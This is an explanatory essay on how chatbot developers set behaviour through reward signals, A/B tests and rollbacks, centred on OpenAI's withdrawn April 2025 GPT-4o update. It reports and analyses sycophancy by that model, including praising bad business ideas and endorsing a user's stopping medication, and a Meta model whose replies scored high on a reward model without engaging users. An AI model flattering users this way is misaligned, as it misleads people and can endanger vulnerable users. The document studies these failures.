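# What AI developers' A/B tests and rollbacks reveal about their value choices

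## How developers test a chatbot's behavior on its users

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns to continue text by training on a vast body of writing. The company that builds a chatbot also decides how readily it agrees with users, how bluntly it corrects them, and how warm it sounds. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta revise these traits repeatedly, testing revisions on a randomly chosen share of users before releasing them to everyone. Occasionally a developer withdraws a version after launch and returns to an earlier one (a rollback), as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users. These tests and rollbacks offer evidence about which goals a developer will sacrifice for others and how a chatbot influences its users.

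### How a developer sets behavior

A chatbot's behavior policy, or how it tends to respond, comes from training and written instructions. Training starts with a base model, which has learned from a large amount of text but has no consistent way of treating users until post-training gives it one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Which signals are used, and how much weight each one gets, shapes the chatbot's behavior.

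A developer can base a reward signal on almost anything it can score. OpenAI's list includes whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules, and whether users like it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compare two responses to the same conversation and pick the more engaging one. A separate reward model then learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Its training minimizes −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other. Other models, trained on the logs of real users, predict whether a person will continue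 the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. Meta used those predictions to help select training examples.

A developer can change a chatbot's manner overnight, without retraining the model, by editing its system prompt. This is text that the developer places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to tell the model how to behave.

Suppose a user plans to leave a salaried job and open a café, has savings that would cover three months' rent, and asks a chatbot for its opinion. The chatbot can praise the user's courage or point out that the money will probably run out before the café attracts enough customers. Praise pleases the user now and may supply some of the confidence that a new business needs. Criticism may protect the user's savings, but it may also drive them to a more agreeable product. A tactful reply can do a little of both, but across millions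 of conversations the model will tend toward one or the other, and the developer's reward signals and system prompt determine which. Setting that tendency is a value choice, meaning a developer's decision about which goods a chatbot's behavior should serve when they conflict.

Under the version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rulebook for model behavior, that was in force in April 2025, the assistant should act as "a firm sounding board" when users want their ideas critiqued, and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". This is a default, and users who explicitly ask for only encouragement can have it, which is a further value choice in favor of user autonomy. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that greater intelligence will not settle such matters. A more capable model can work out the right answer in mathematics, but what counts as helpful and safe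 is "the product of inherently value-laden decision-making". OpenAI also says it intends to optimize responses for user benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. It concedes that its models do not fully match the rulebook, partly because training can teach behavior that conflicts with it. Reward weights and launch decisions are therefore better evidence than a published rule of the value choices a developer actually makes.

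Outsiders seldom see those weights. A partial exception is Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to estimate the probability of each of 39 user behaviors after a reply, including voicing an insight, thanking the chatbot, complaining, and coming back on a later day. The value of a reply is the weighted sum V = Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of behavior i and wᵢ is the weight the developer gives it. The researchers tried different weights on conversations in which a second model played the user. Rewarding only signs that the user agreed with the chatbot produced about 95 percent of the gain in predicted return visits that a broad mix of signals did, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed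 less. Rewarding only signs of therapeutic progress barely changed predicted return visits, but the simulated users voiced more insight and more negative emotion.

The team favored a mix of 26 signals, the only mix that raised positive emotion and appreciation without a statistically significant change in distress. Another weighting scored higher on predicted return visits, but partly by discouraging users from writing much. In rejecting it, the team made a value judgment that users' openness mattered more than the predicted gain in retention.

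### The review before launch

In May 2025, OpenAI described four kinds of pre-launch checks. One kind, offline evaluations, tests the candidate model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. These evaluations involve no users, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be.

Expert spot checks are less formal. Experienced model designers who know the rulebook well spend long sessions talking with the candidate model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and describes them as partly a matter of taste. They are meant to catch problems that automated evaluations and user tests miss.

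At the time, safety evaluations were the only part of OpenAI's review in which a bad result could formally block a launch. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For models that might be more capable than any before them, OpenAI added tests for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and "red teaming", in which testers inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behavior. It also measured deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), but used those results more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

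Small A/B tests were the last of the four kinds of check, and the only kind that involved the product's ordinary users. Once a candidate looked like an improvement and had passed the safety checks, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and looked at aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two side-by-side replies, and patterns of use. These figures, taken from product logs, are called engagement metrics.

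OpenAI has since extended the review. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, and has the candidate model write a new one. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, stripped of identifying details, and forecast how often 20 kinds of undesired behavior would appear after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. This method improves on hand-written test questions because the prompts come from actual use. But it generates only a single reply, so developers still need experiments on people to learn how users would react.

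### How an A/B test works

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares what they do. Each group is called an arm. Typically, one arm keeps the current version (the control) and another gets the change (the treatment). The developer picks an outcome to measure, such as whether a user returns the next day, and runs the test for a set period. The treatment effect is the difference the change causes in that outcome.

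To measure what a new version causes, a developer would ideally watch the same person use both versions over the same days and compare the outcomes. *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) states the problem in standard statistical notation. Each user n has two potential outcomes, Yₙ(1) under the new version and Yₙ(0) under the old, and the average treatment effect is the mean of Yₙ(1) − Yₙ(0) over all users. Nobody can compute this effect directly, because each user sees only one version. The experimenter instead estimates it by subtracting the average outcome in the control arm from the average outcome in the treatment arm.

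Comparing outcomes between versions would mislead if users picked their own version. People who rush to try a new chatbot are probably keener than other users and would return more often whatever it said to them. Random assignment removes this problem because it doesn't depend on keenness, age, mood or anything else about a user. With enough people, the groups come out alike, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and the product change is the only systematic difference between them. Any gap in the outcome is then due to either the change or random noise (*Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments*, 2020). *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) lists the practical requirements: assignment must be fast, a returning user must land in the same group, and assignment in one experiment must be independent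 of assignment in every other.

In an invented example, a developer gives 100,000 users a chatbot that praises business plans more freely and leaves another 100,000 with the existing one. The next day, 61.0 percent of the first group return, against 60.4 percent of the second. The estimated treatment effect is 0.6 percentage points, or 600 extra people. Chance alone would shift such a difference by a few tenths of a point, and the 95 percent confidence interval (a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 points. The developer can conclude that the new version brought people back. With only 10,000 users in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from roughly −0.8 to 2.0 points, and the developer could not rule out that the change had no effect or lowered the return rate. Tests therefore need many people to detect small effects, which can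 matter in a large product. With 50 million users, 0.6 points is 300,000 people a day. This test measures only whether users return, not how many now think better of a bad plan.

In a live trial of Ash, Zhu and colleagues gave users a version trained on a mix of signals. It significantly improved retention, the rate at which users come back, over several time spans, and signs of therapeutic progress also rose. Users had opted in to research use of their de-identified data when they signed up, but their assignment to experiments rests on the terms of service, which is a weaker basis.

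Meta's tests of its AI characters follow the same pattern. Nie and colleagues typically gave each arm 10 percent of traffic and read the results after seven days. They measured "breadth", the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, and "depth", the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 improved both, by up to 8.8 percent for breadth and 19.4 percent for depth. The depth figures are less reliable because they leave out users who never engaged. A new model may change who those users are, so the groups being compared may no longer be fully random. The eighth model shows why developers run live tests, because training had led it to write replies that scored well but did not engage people. Meta's reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's about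 71 percent of the time on prompts from real users, an unusually high rate, but in the live test breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 percent.

### Scale, length and control

Chatbot makers inherited A/B testing from websites and apps. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts from three days to three months, though at least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for longer. Companies consider the results alongside other factors when deciding whether to launch a change. These figures cover search engines, social networks, streaming and travel services. The paper says only that chatbots may present a similar evaluation problem, with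 changes to the model or system prompt instead of a ranking algorithm.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) draws on 27 experiments with one of Meta's AI assistants. These compared versions that ranged from successive stages of a model's training to small edits of the system prompt. The paper calls randomized experiments "the decision standard" for engagement, but each one uses up traffic, takes seven days to give a result and can settle only a few of the comparisons that teams want. It therefore proposes an offline score that predicts which candidates will do well. On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the score never predicted the wrong direction. It is meant only for choosing what to test first, and the final decision still depends on a live experiment.

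Only the developer can run such an experiment on a product's ordinary users, because it operates the servers that determine which model answers which person, writes the system prompt, and holds the logs that show who came back. An outside researcher can build a chatbot and run an experiment with volunteers, but the volunteers know they are in a study and are not the product's ordinary users. The researcher also can't get the same comparison by observing ordinary users, because the company decides who gets which version. Public collections of conversations don't give researchers that control, but they help a little with other tasks. When OpenAI repeated its replay method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using the company's own recent data.

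A few companies can measure fairly precisely how changing a chatbot's manner affects what very large numbers of people do. The public learns the results when a company chooses to describe them or when something goes wrong. What can we learn from the tests, and the decisions that follow them, about a developer's priorities and a chatbot's influence on its users? Why do developers measure clicks and return visits, when a chatbot may also change what people believe? And who besides the developer should see the results?

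## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, from test to withdrawal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. An update released that April had done well in OpenAI's A/B test but drew complaints right away, and OpenAI had withdrawn it by the following Tuesday. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong: *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29, and a longer postmortem on May 2 that also describes the launch checks of the time. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added a view from inside the company, based on interviews for The New York Times with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. The exact dates and most of the technical diagnosis come from OpenAI. The internal names of the versions, the measures on which the update won, and the details of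 a staff warning come from the employees.

### The test and the warning

Between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and the spring of 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI says its staff often test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model, and then evaluate that model for launch. For the April update, engineers built many candidates with slightly different training recipes, aiming for better science, coding and "intuition". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the engineers kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested those with some users.

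One candidate, which employees called HH, stood out. In its own account, OpenAI says only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. Neither OpenAI nor the employees gave the size of these effects.

HH also had to go through an expert spot check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

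OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, in which some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for a while, but according to the company nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test findings, but they leave different impressions of how much the people who approved the launch knew. A feeling that something is off is easier to overrule than a specific complaint that the model flatters people.

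The company then had to choose between the test results and the testers' doubts. It launched HH, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model. A week after the release, it called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the spot checks. That criticism is fair, but the testers had no measurement to support their doubts. OpenAI's rules for the model prohibited sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rival developer Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

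### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and finished it on April 25. In its *Model Release Notes* for April 25, OpenAI said the update brought better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better timing in saving memories about the user, and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive in guiding conversations. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Neowin (2025) reported that the update reached ChatGPT users but not outside developers, and that OpenAI released no new benchmark scores, saying the improvements were hard to quantify.

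Users complained right away that ChatGPT was giving them unearned praise. One person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the episode by four former US government technologists, collects reports of more worrying replies, in which the chatbot endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication and told another user that they were a divine messenger. These are individual reports, and nobody has published a count of how often such replies occurred. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

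Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the quickest fix available. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the change. The old version included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to be warm and honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

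On Monday the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, but had found "an antidote" (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" wording had not caused the problem, and other observers told Willison that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap, because training had put the model's habits into its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A few sentences of instruction could restrain those habits but not change the weights.

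OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday, April 28. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users were back on the earlier version by Tuesday morning, and Altman said paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). The earlier version dated from late March, and employees called it GG.

### How training produced the flattery

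On April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback when shaping the update and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its May 2 postmortem described the mechanism in more detail but presented this as an early assessment.

HH combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them, so a model trained on the clicks can learn to agree more.

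OpenAI believes that the new changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping that tendency in check. The company does not describe what this signal consists of.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward for a reply is R = (1 − w)P + wF, where P is its score on the primary signal, F is its score on user feedback, and w is the weight given to feedback. The would-be café owner asks for an opinion, and the model tries two replies. The candid reply scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on F, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 on P and 0.9 on F. When w is 0.2, the candid reply gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.58. When w is 0.6, the flattering reply does, 0.74 to 0.62. The order flips once w passes 3/7 (about 0.43), even though the scores on each signal stay the same. Reinforcement learning repeats this comparison over many prompts, so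 a modest shift in weights can make the model flatter users in general.

In the employees' simpler account, reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams that examined the changes in HH after the launch concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits the postmortem, but OpenAI was more cautious about blaming a single change and thought each might have contributed in combination with the others. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. The company could separate the causes by training versions of HH with one change removed at a time and measuring how much each version flatters users, but it has not published such a comparison.

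The diagnosis also explains why the review missed the fault. Testing each change separately could not reveal a problem that arose only when the changes were combined. The offline evaluations covered the combined model and generally looked good, but they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. OpenAI says the A/B test lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. Part of that test's evidence came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings of this kind. A high approval rate alone therefore could not show whether the model had become more helpful or better at pleasing people.

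### Why test users and the public disagreed

Random assignment should make test users resemble everyone else, so a version that pleased the test group may also have pleased the public on average. But the people who complain online are not an average sample. Suppose HH made nine in ten users 1 percentage point more likely to return the next day, and the tenth 4 points less likely. The average effect would be a gain of 0.5 points, and the test would count as a success. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so one in ten would be 50 million annoyed people, enough to fill social media with complaints.

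The public record fits this explanation fairly well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, and the backlash came quickly, as one would expect if a minority disliked HH from the start. Tastes evidently differ even among vocal users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025, thousands of users reportedly objected, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days (SiliconANGLE (2025)). Some said GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI has never said what share of HH's test users disliked it, though, so the size of the unhappy minority is unknown.

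Repeated exposure may also have mattered. A thumbs-up or a side-by-side choice rates a single reply, and a compliment that is pleasant once can be tiresome the tenth time. In its first postmortem, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, which points toward this explanation. But HH reportedly also won on daily return, which depends on more than one reply and should have suffered if people were tiring of the model. The complaints also began almost at once, which left little time for irritation to build up.

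The same effect could also have occurred more quickly. Users in a small test see only their own conversations, and may reasonably take praise for a business plan as a judgment of the plan. After the launch, people posted screenshots of their conversations, which showed that ChatGPT praised nearly everything. Some users then fed it deliberately bad ideas, such as the cereal café, which ordinary users in a test would have had little reason to do. This would explain both the good test results and the sudden backlash, but it is a guess, because no published data compare users who had seen the screenshots with users who had not.

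A familiar problem in A/B tests is that people sometimes use a changed product more because it is new, and the effect fades. Novelty may have inflated HH's results, especially if the test was short. It does not explain the backlash well, because the new model should have been most appealing in its first days, when the complaints came. A treatment effect that shrank over the course of the test would suggest novelty, but OpenAI has not released daily results.

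The evidence best supports the explanation that a minority of users disliked HH and that the favorable average hid their dissatisfaction. Publicity probably made this minority larger. Nothing in the record shows that most users disliked HH.

### The version that OpenAI kept

The rollback returned users to a model that also flattered them. During the backlash, Altman wrote in a post, which Fortune quoted in full, that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though they had some very good parts. He wrote "updates" in the plural, which includes GG, the update of March 27.

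Before HH's public release, eWeek was already reporting users' complaints that GPT-4o was too eager to please and would not push back on even their worst ideas. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces a post from April 18, a week before the release, in which a user calls ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met". In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that those emails alerted the company to the new behavior.

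Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's postmortems do not give this reason and describe the restored model only as an earlier version with more balanced responses. GG's responses may well be more balanced than HH's, but OpenAI has published no sycophancy score for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much flattery the rollback removed.

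OpenAI says the April update introduced an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If GG was already too sycophantic in March, that signal cannot be the whole cause. OpenAI had used such clicks in some form before, which may have made the March update too agreeable, or there may be another cause that the company has not described.

The restored GG differed slightly from the March version because OpenAI also adjusted its system prompt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public document on that model's safety testing, such an edit affects a model's output less than post-training does. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 arrived in August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters do not attribute the cases to particular versions,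 so the cases cannot show how much harm resulted from keeping GG. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### What became of the promises

OpenAI's two postmortems contain about a dozen commitments. The most concrete was to build sycophancy evaluations into the launch process, and the company did so for GPT-5. Staff took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69 percent lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent lower for paying users.

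The second measurement addresses the weakness in testing that let HH through. An A/B test that counts flattering replies can catch a model that users enjoy because it flatters them, which a test based on clicks and return visits cannot. But OpenAI called the A/B figures preliminary. It also trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score, so part of the improvement on the fixed messages may reflect what that score detects. A model can also learn to flatter more subtly. A week before GPT-5's release, Georgetown researchers had complained that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The system card supplied some details but no independent verification.

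OpenAI kept testing for sycophancy after that, at least for a time. Soon after launching GPT-5, it made the model warmer in response to complaints that it was too formal, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes the announcement, which gives no figures.

Later system cards covered related problems. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced evaluations of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and of replies to users who show signs of delusion or mania. It had worked on these replies with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) added both evaluations to the standard review before launch and reported early results from A/B tests, but it gave no sycophancy score.

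OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) adds simulated conversations in which a model plays a difficult user over many turns. These tests come closest to addressing OpenAI's admission on April 29, 2025, that it had not accounted for how interactions change over time. But they count only replies that break a safety policy, and a chatbot could praise a hopeless café plan throughout a long conversation without breaking a policy on emotional reliance or mental health. The card also lacks a sycophancy score, as do the safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the default models of August 2026, has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but the public can no longer compare scores from one model to the next.

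OpenAI kept several smaller promises. In August 2025, alongside GPT-5, it gave users a choice of four personalities named Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd (Çıtak, 2025, *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy*). It had said it was exploring broader, democratic feedback on default behavior, and in September 2025 it revised its rulebook partly in response to public input. It also announces small changes more readily. In March 2026, it told users that an update would cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe".

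OpenAI had promised that such announcements would include known limitations. The notes for a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode listed them, but the short notes on changes of tone in 2026 do not. The release notes, which run to August 2026, also do not mention the opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI planned to add before some launches, though it could have run one without announcing it there. The company has not shown whether it now gives more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback in training, as it said on April 29 that it would.

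Monitoring after launch did catch a different problem in June 2025. OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The version was meant to improve the length of responses. OpenAI said it withdrew the version because its own automated tools had detected an increase in content flags, but it did not explain what kind of content had triggered them.

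OpenAI said it would treat problems of behavior and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it had only proxy measurements or expert impressions and the A/B test looked good. This is its most important promise and the hardest to check, because a blocked launch leaves no public trace. The absence of known cases therefore proves little. Some launches that went ahead are more informative. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the model it replaced, both on the offline evaluation and, with low statistical confidence, in A/B tests. OpenAI released it and said it was investigating.

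In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though the share of replies that complied with policy in simulated conversations about self-harm, which are deliberately extreme, had fallen from 96.7 to 90.1 percent, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI reported no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments. Those experiments suited the purpose better than the test of HH because they looked for bad replies rather than satisfied users. But OpenAI had warned in 2025 that A/B tests give imprecise estimates of such rare events, so the lack of a visible increase is weak reassurance. OpenAI's promise of May 2025 did not specify how bad a proxy result must be to stop a launch, and these releases show that a decline in a proxy does not stop one automatically.

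## What launch and rollback decisions reveal about a developer's priorities

OpenAI launched the April 2025 update because test users liked it, although some of its expert testers had doubts. The decision may show that the company cared more about pleasing users than about giving them honest replies. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for this kind of inference from choices to priorities. Someone who buys the more expensive of two coffees presumably thinks the better taste is worth the extra money, but they may have misread the price or not noticed the cheaper coffee. Similarly, a company that launches an update may have misjudged its effects or overlooked an alternative.

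### From a decision to a weight

Suppose a developer judges a candidate model on two things. E is the change in engagement that the A/B test measures. J is the experts' judgment of the model's behavior, which is positive if they think it better than the current version and negative if they think it worse. The developer launches when

w_E × E + w_J × J > 0,

where w_E and w_J are the weights it gives to engagement and to expert judgment. If E is positive and J is negative, a launch puts a lower bound on the relative weight of engagement: w_E / w_J must be greater than −J / E.

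Suppose a candidate raises the next-day return rate by 0.6 percentage points, and the experts score it −3 on a scale from −10 to 10. Launching it implies that w_E / w_J is greater than 3 / 0.6, or 5, so one percentage point on the return rate is worth more to this developer than five points of expert approval. If the developer then holds back another candidate that gains 0.5 percentage points and scores −4, that implies a ratio of at most 4 / 0.5, or 8. The two decisions place the ratio between 5 and 8.

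We can infer much less from the first launch alone, because developers with ratios of 6 and 600 would both have made it. The figure also depends on the scales, so it is useful mainly for comparing decisions by the same developer. Refusals are as informative as launches. When Ash's developers rejected the version with more predicted return visits, they revealed an upper limit on the weight they gave to such visits.

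The inference holds only if the developer knew of the trade-off, believed its experts, and had no other reason to launch. If the executive who approved the launch didn't know about the score of −3, the decision shows nothing about how much they value expert judgment.

The bound is weaker if the developer doubts the experts. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the experts are right, and that otherwise the candidate's behavior is no worse than before. The expected score is then −0.6, and the bound on w_E / w_J falls from 5 to 1. An outsider can't tell from the launch alone whether the developer cares little about flattery or doubts that the model flatters.

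Other benefits also lower the bound. If the candidate is better at mathematics too, and the developer values that improvement as much as 2 points of expert approval, the bound falls to about 1.7. If the improvement is worth more than 3 points, the developer would launch the candidate even without giving engagement any weight.

A developer may also value return visits only as evidence of usefulness. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company pays attention to whether people return because a return shows that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. A developer that wants usefulness will make the same launches as one that wants only visits until they learn that flattery can raise the number of visits. After that, only the developer that wants usefulness has a reason to discount such gains. OpenAI learned this about flattery in April 2025, so its later decisions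 are better evidence of its priorities than the launch of HH.

### Preference or mistake

People outside OpenAI cannot calculate a bound for HH, because the company has published neither the size of the engagement gain nor any score from its experts. They can still check the three conditions.

OpenAI knew that its evidence conflicted. In its postmortem, OpenAI says it asked itself whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It is less clear whether the people who approved the launch knew that the complaint was about flattery, because the company and its employees describe the warning differently.

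OpenAI apparently gave its testers too little credence. It says it realized only afterward that they had noticed something its evaluations and metrics had missed. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, gave a compatible explanation on Reddit, quoted by Georgetown Law, that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Both statements came from an interested party after a public embarrassment, and misreading the evidence is easier to admit than preferring engagement to honesty. They are still plausible, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have measured what made the testers uneasy.

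HH also fails the condition that the developer had no other reason to launch it. It was expected to give better results in science and coding and to make better use of memory, and those gains might have justified a launch even without an increase in return visits.

The launch by itself therefore does not show that OpenAI preferred engagement, though the company's habits offer some support for that reading. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told them that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger was talking about a debate over companion chatbots that began in 2020, not about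 HH.

The rollback counts somewhat in favor of OpenAI's account. A company that had knowingly sacrificed honesty to get more return visits would have had a reason to keep HH, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. By then, though, people were mocking ChatGPT on social media, which gave OpenAI another reason to withdraw HH. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as part of one of its three goals. The withdrawal shows that flattery and bad publicity together outweighed whatever HH had gained, but not whether flattery alone would have been enough.

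OpenAI's choice of a replacement is easier to interpret. Altman had publicly called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, so the company knew the problem was real. If, as reported, it went back only as far as GG to keep that version's technical gains, it valued those gains more than removing the remaining flattery, at least for the time being. Engagement may not have influenced the decision.

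OpenAI is probably right that it made a mistake, but the mistake reflected a value choice, even if nobody at the company wanted ChatGPT to flatter people. When the test result was good but experts were uneasy, the company required the experts to prove their case. It could have waited while reviewers counted flattering replies in the test group's conversations, much as it did a few months later for GPT-5. Launching without that check implies that OpenAI worried more about delaying a good update than about releasing a flattering one.

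### What a developer decides to measure

A developer reveals some of its priorities before any test result arrives, through the versions it builds and the outcomes it records. If OpenAI designed none of the April candidates to be more candid, for instance, the test could have selected a more candid model only by luck. An outcome that nobody measures or reports has no influence on the launch decision, however much the company cares about it.

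OpenAI tracked ChatGPT usage long before it tested for flattery. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. OpenAI first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in the fall of 2024.

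Part of this delay is innocent, because counting visits is easier than judging whether someone deserves praise. But Anthropic's 2022 evaluation shows that the task was feasible, and OpenAI had already begun work on its own evaluation when HH came out. OpenAI evidently considered it more urgent to know how many people came back than how often the chatbot flattered them. That is ordinary for a consumer business and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was indifferent to flattery. OpenAI has since added measures of sycophancy and emotional reliance to its evaluations and some of its A/B tests, which is evidence that its priorities changed after the rollback.

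### Training on users' choices

In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal described how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, providing more direct evidence of the value the company places on users' approval. The article, reposted on a blog by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, says that ChatGPT showed people two replies to the same message, millions of times a day, and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. It resembles Meta's method for its AI characters, but with ordinary users instead of trained annotators.

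Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' replies. According to internal dashboards, the approach also led to a large rise in daily active users, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued to use them in later updates.

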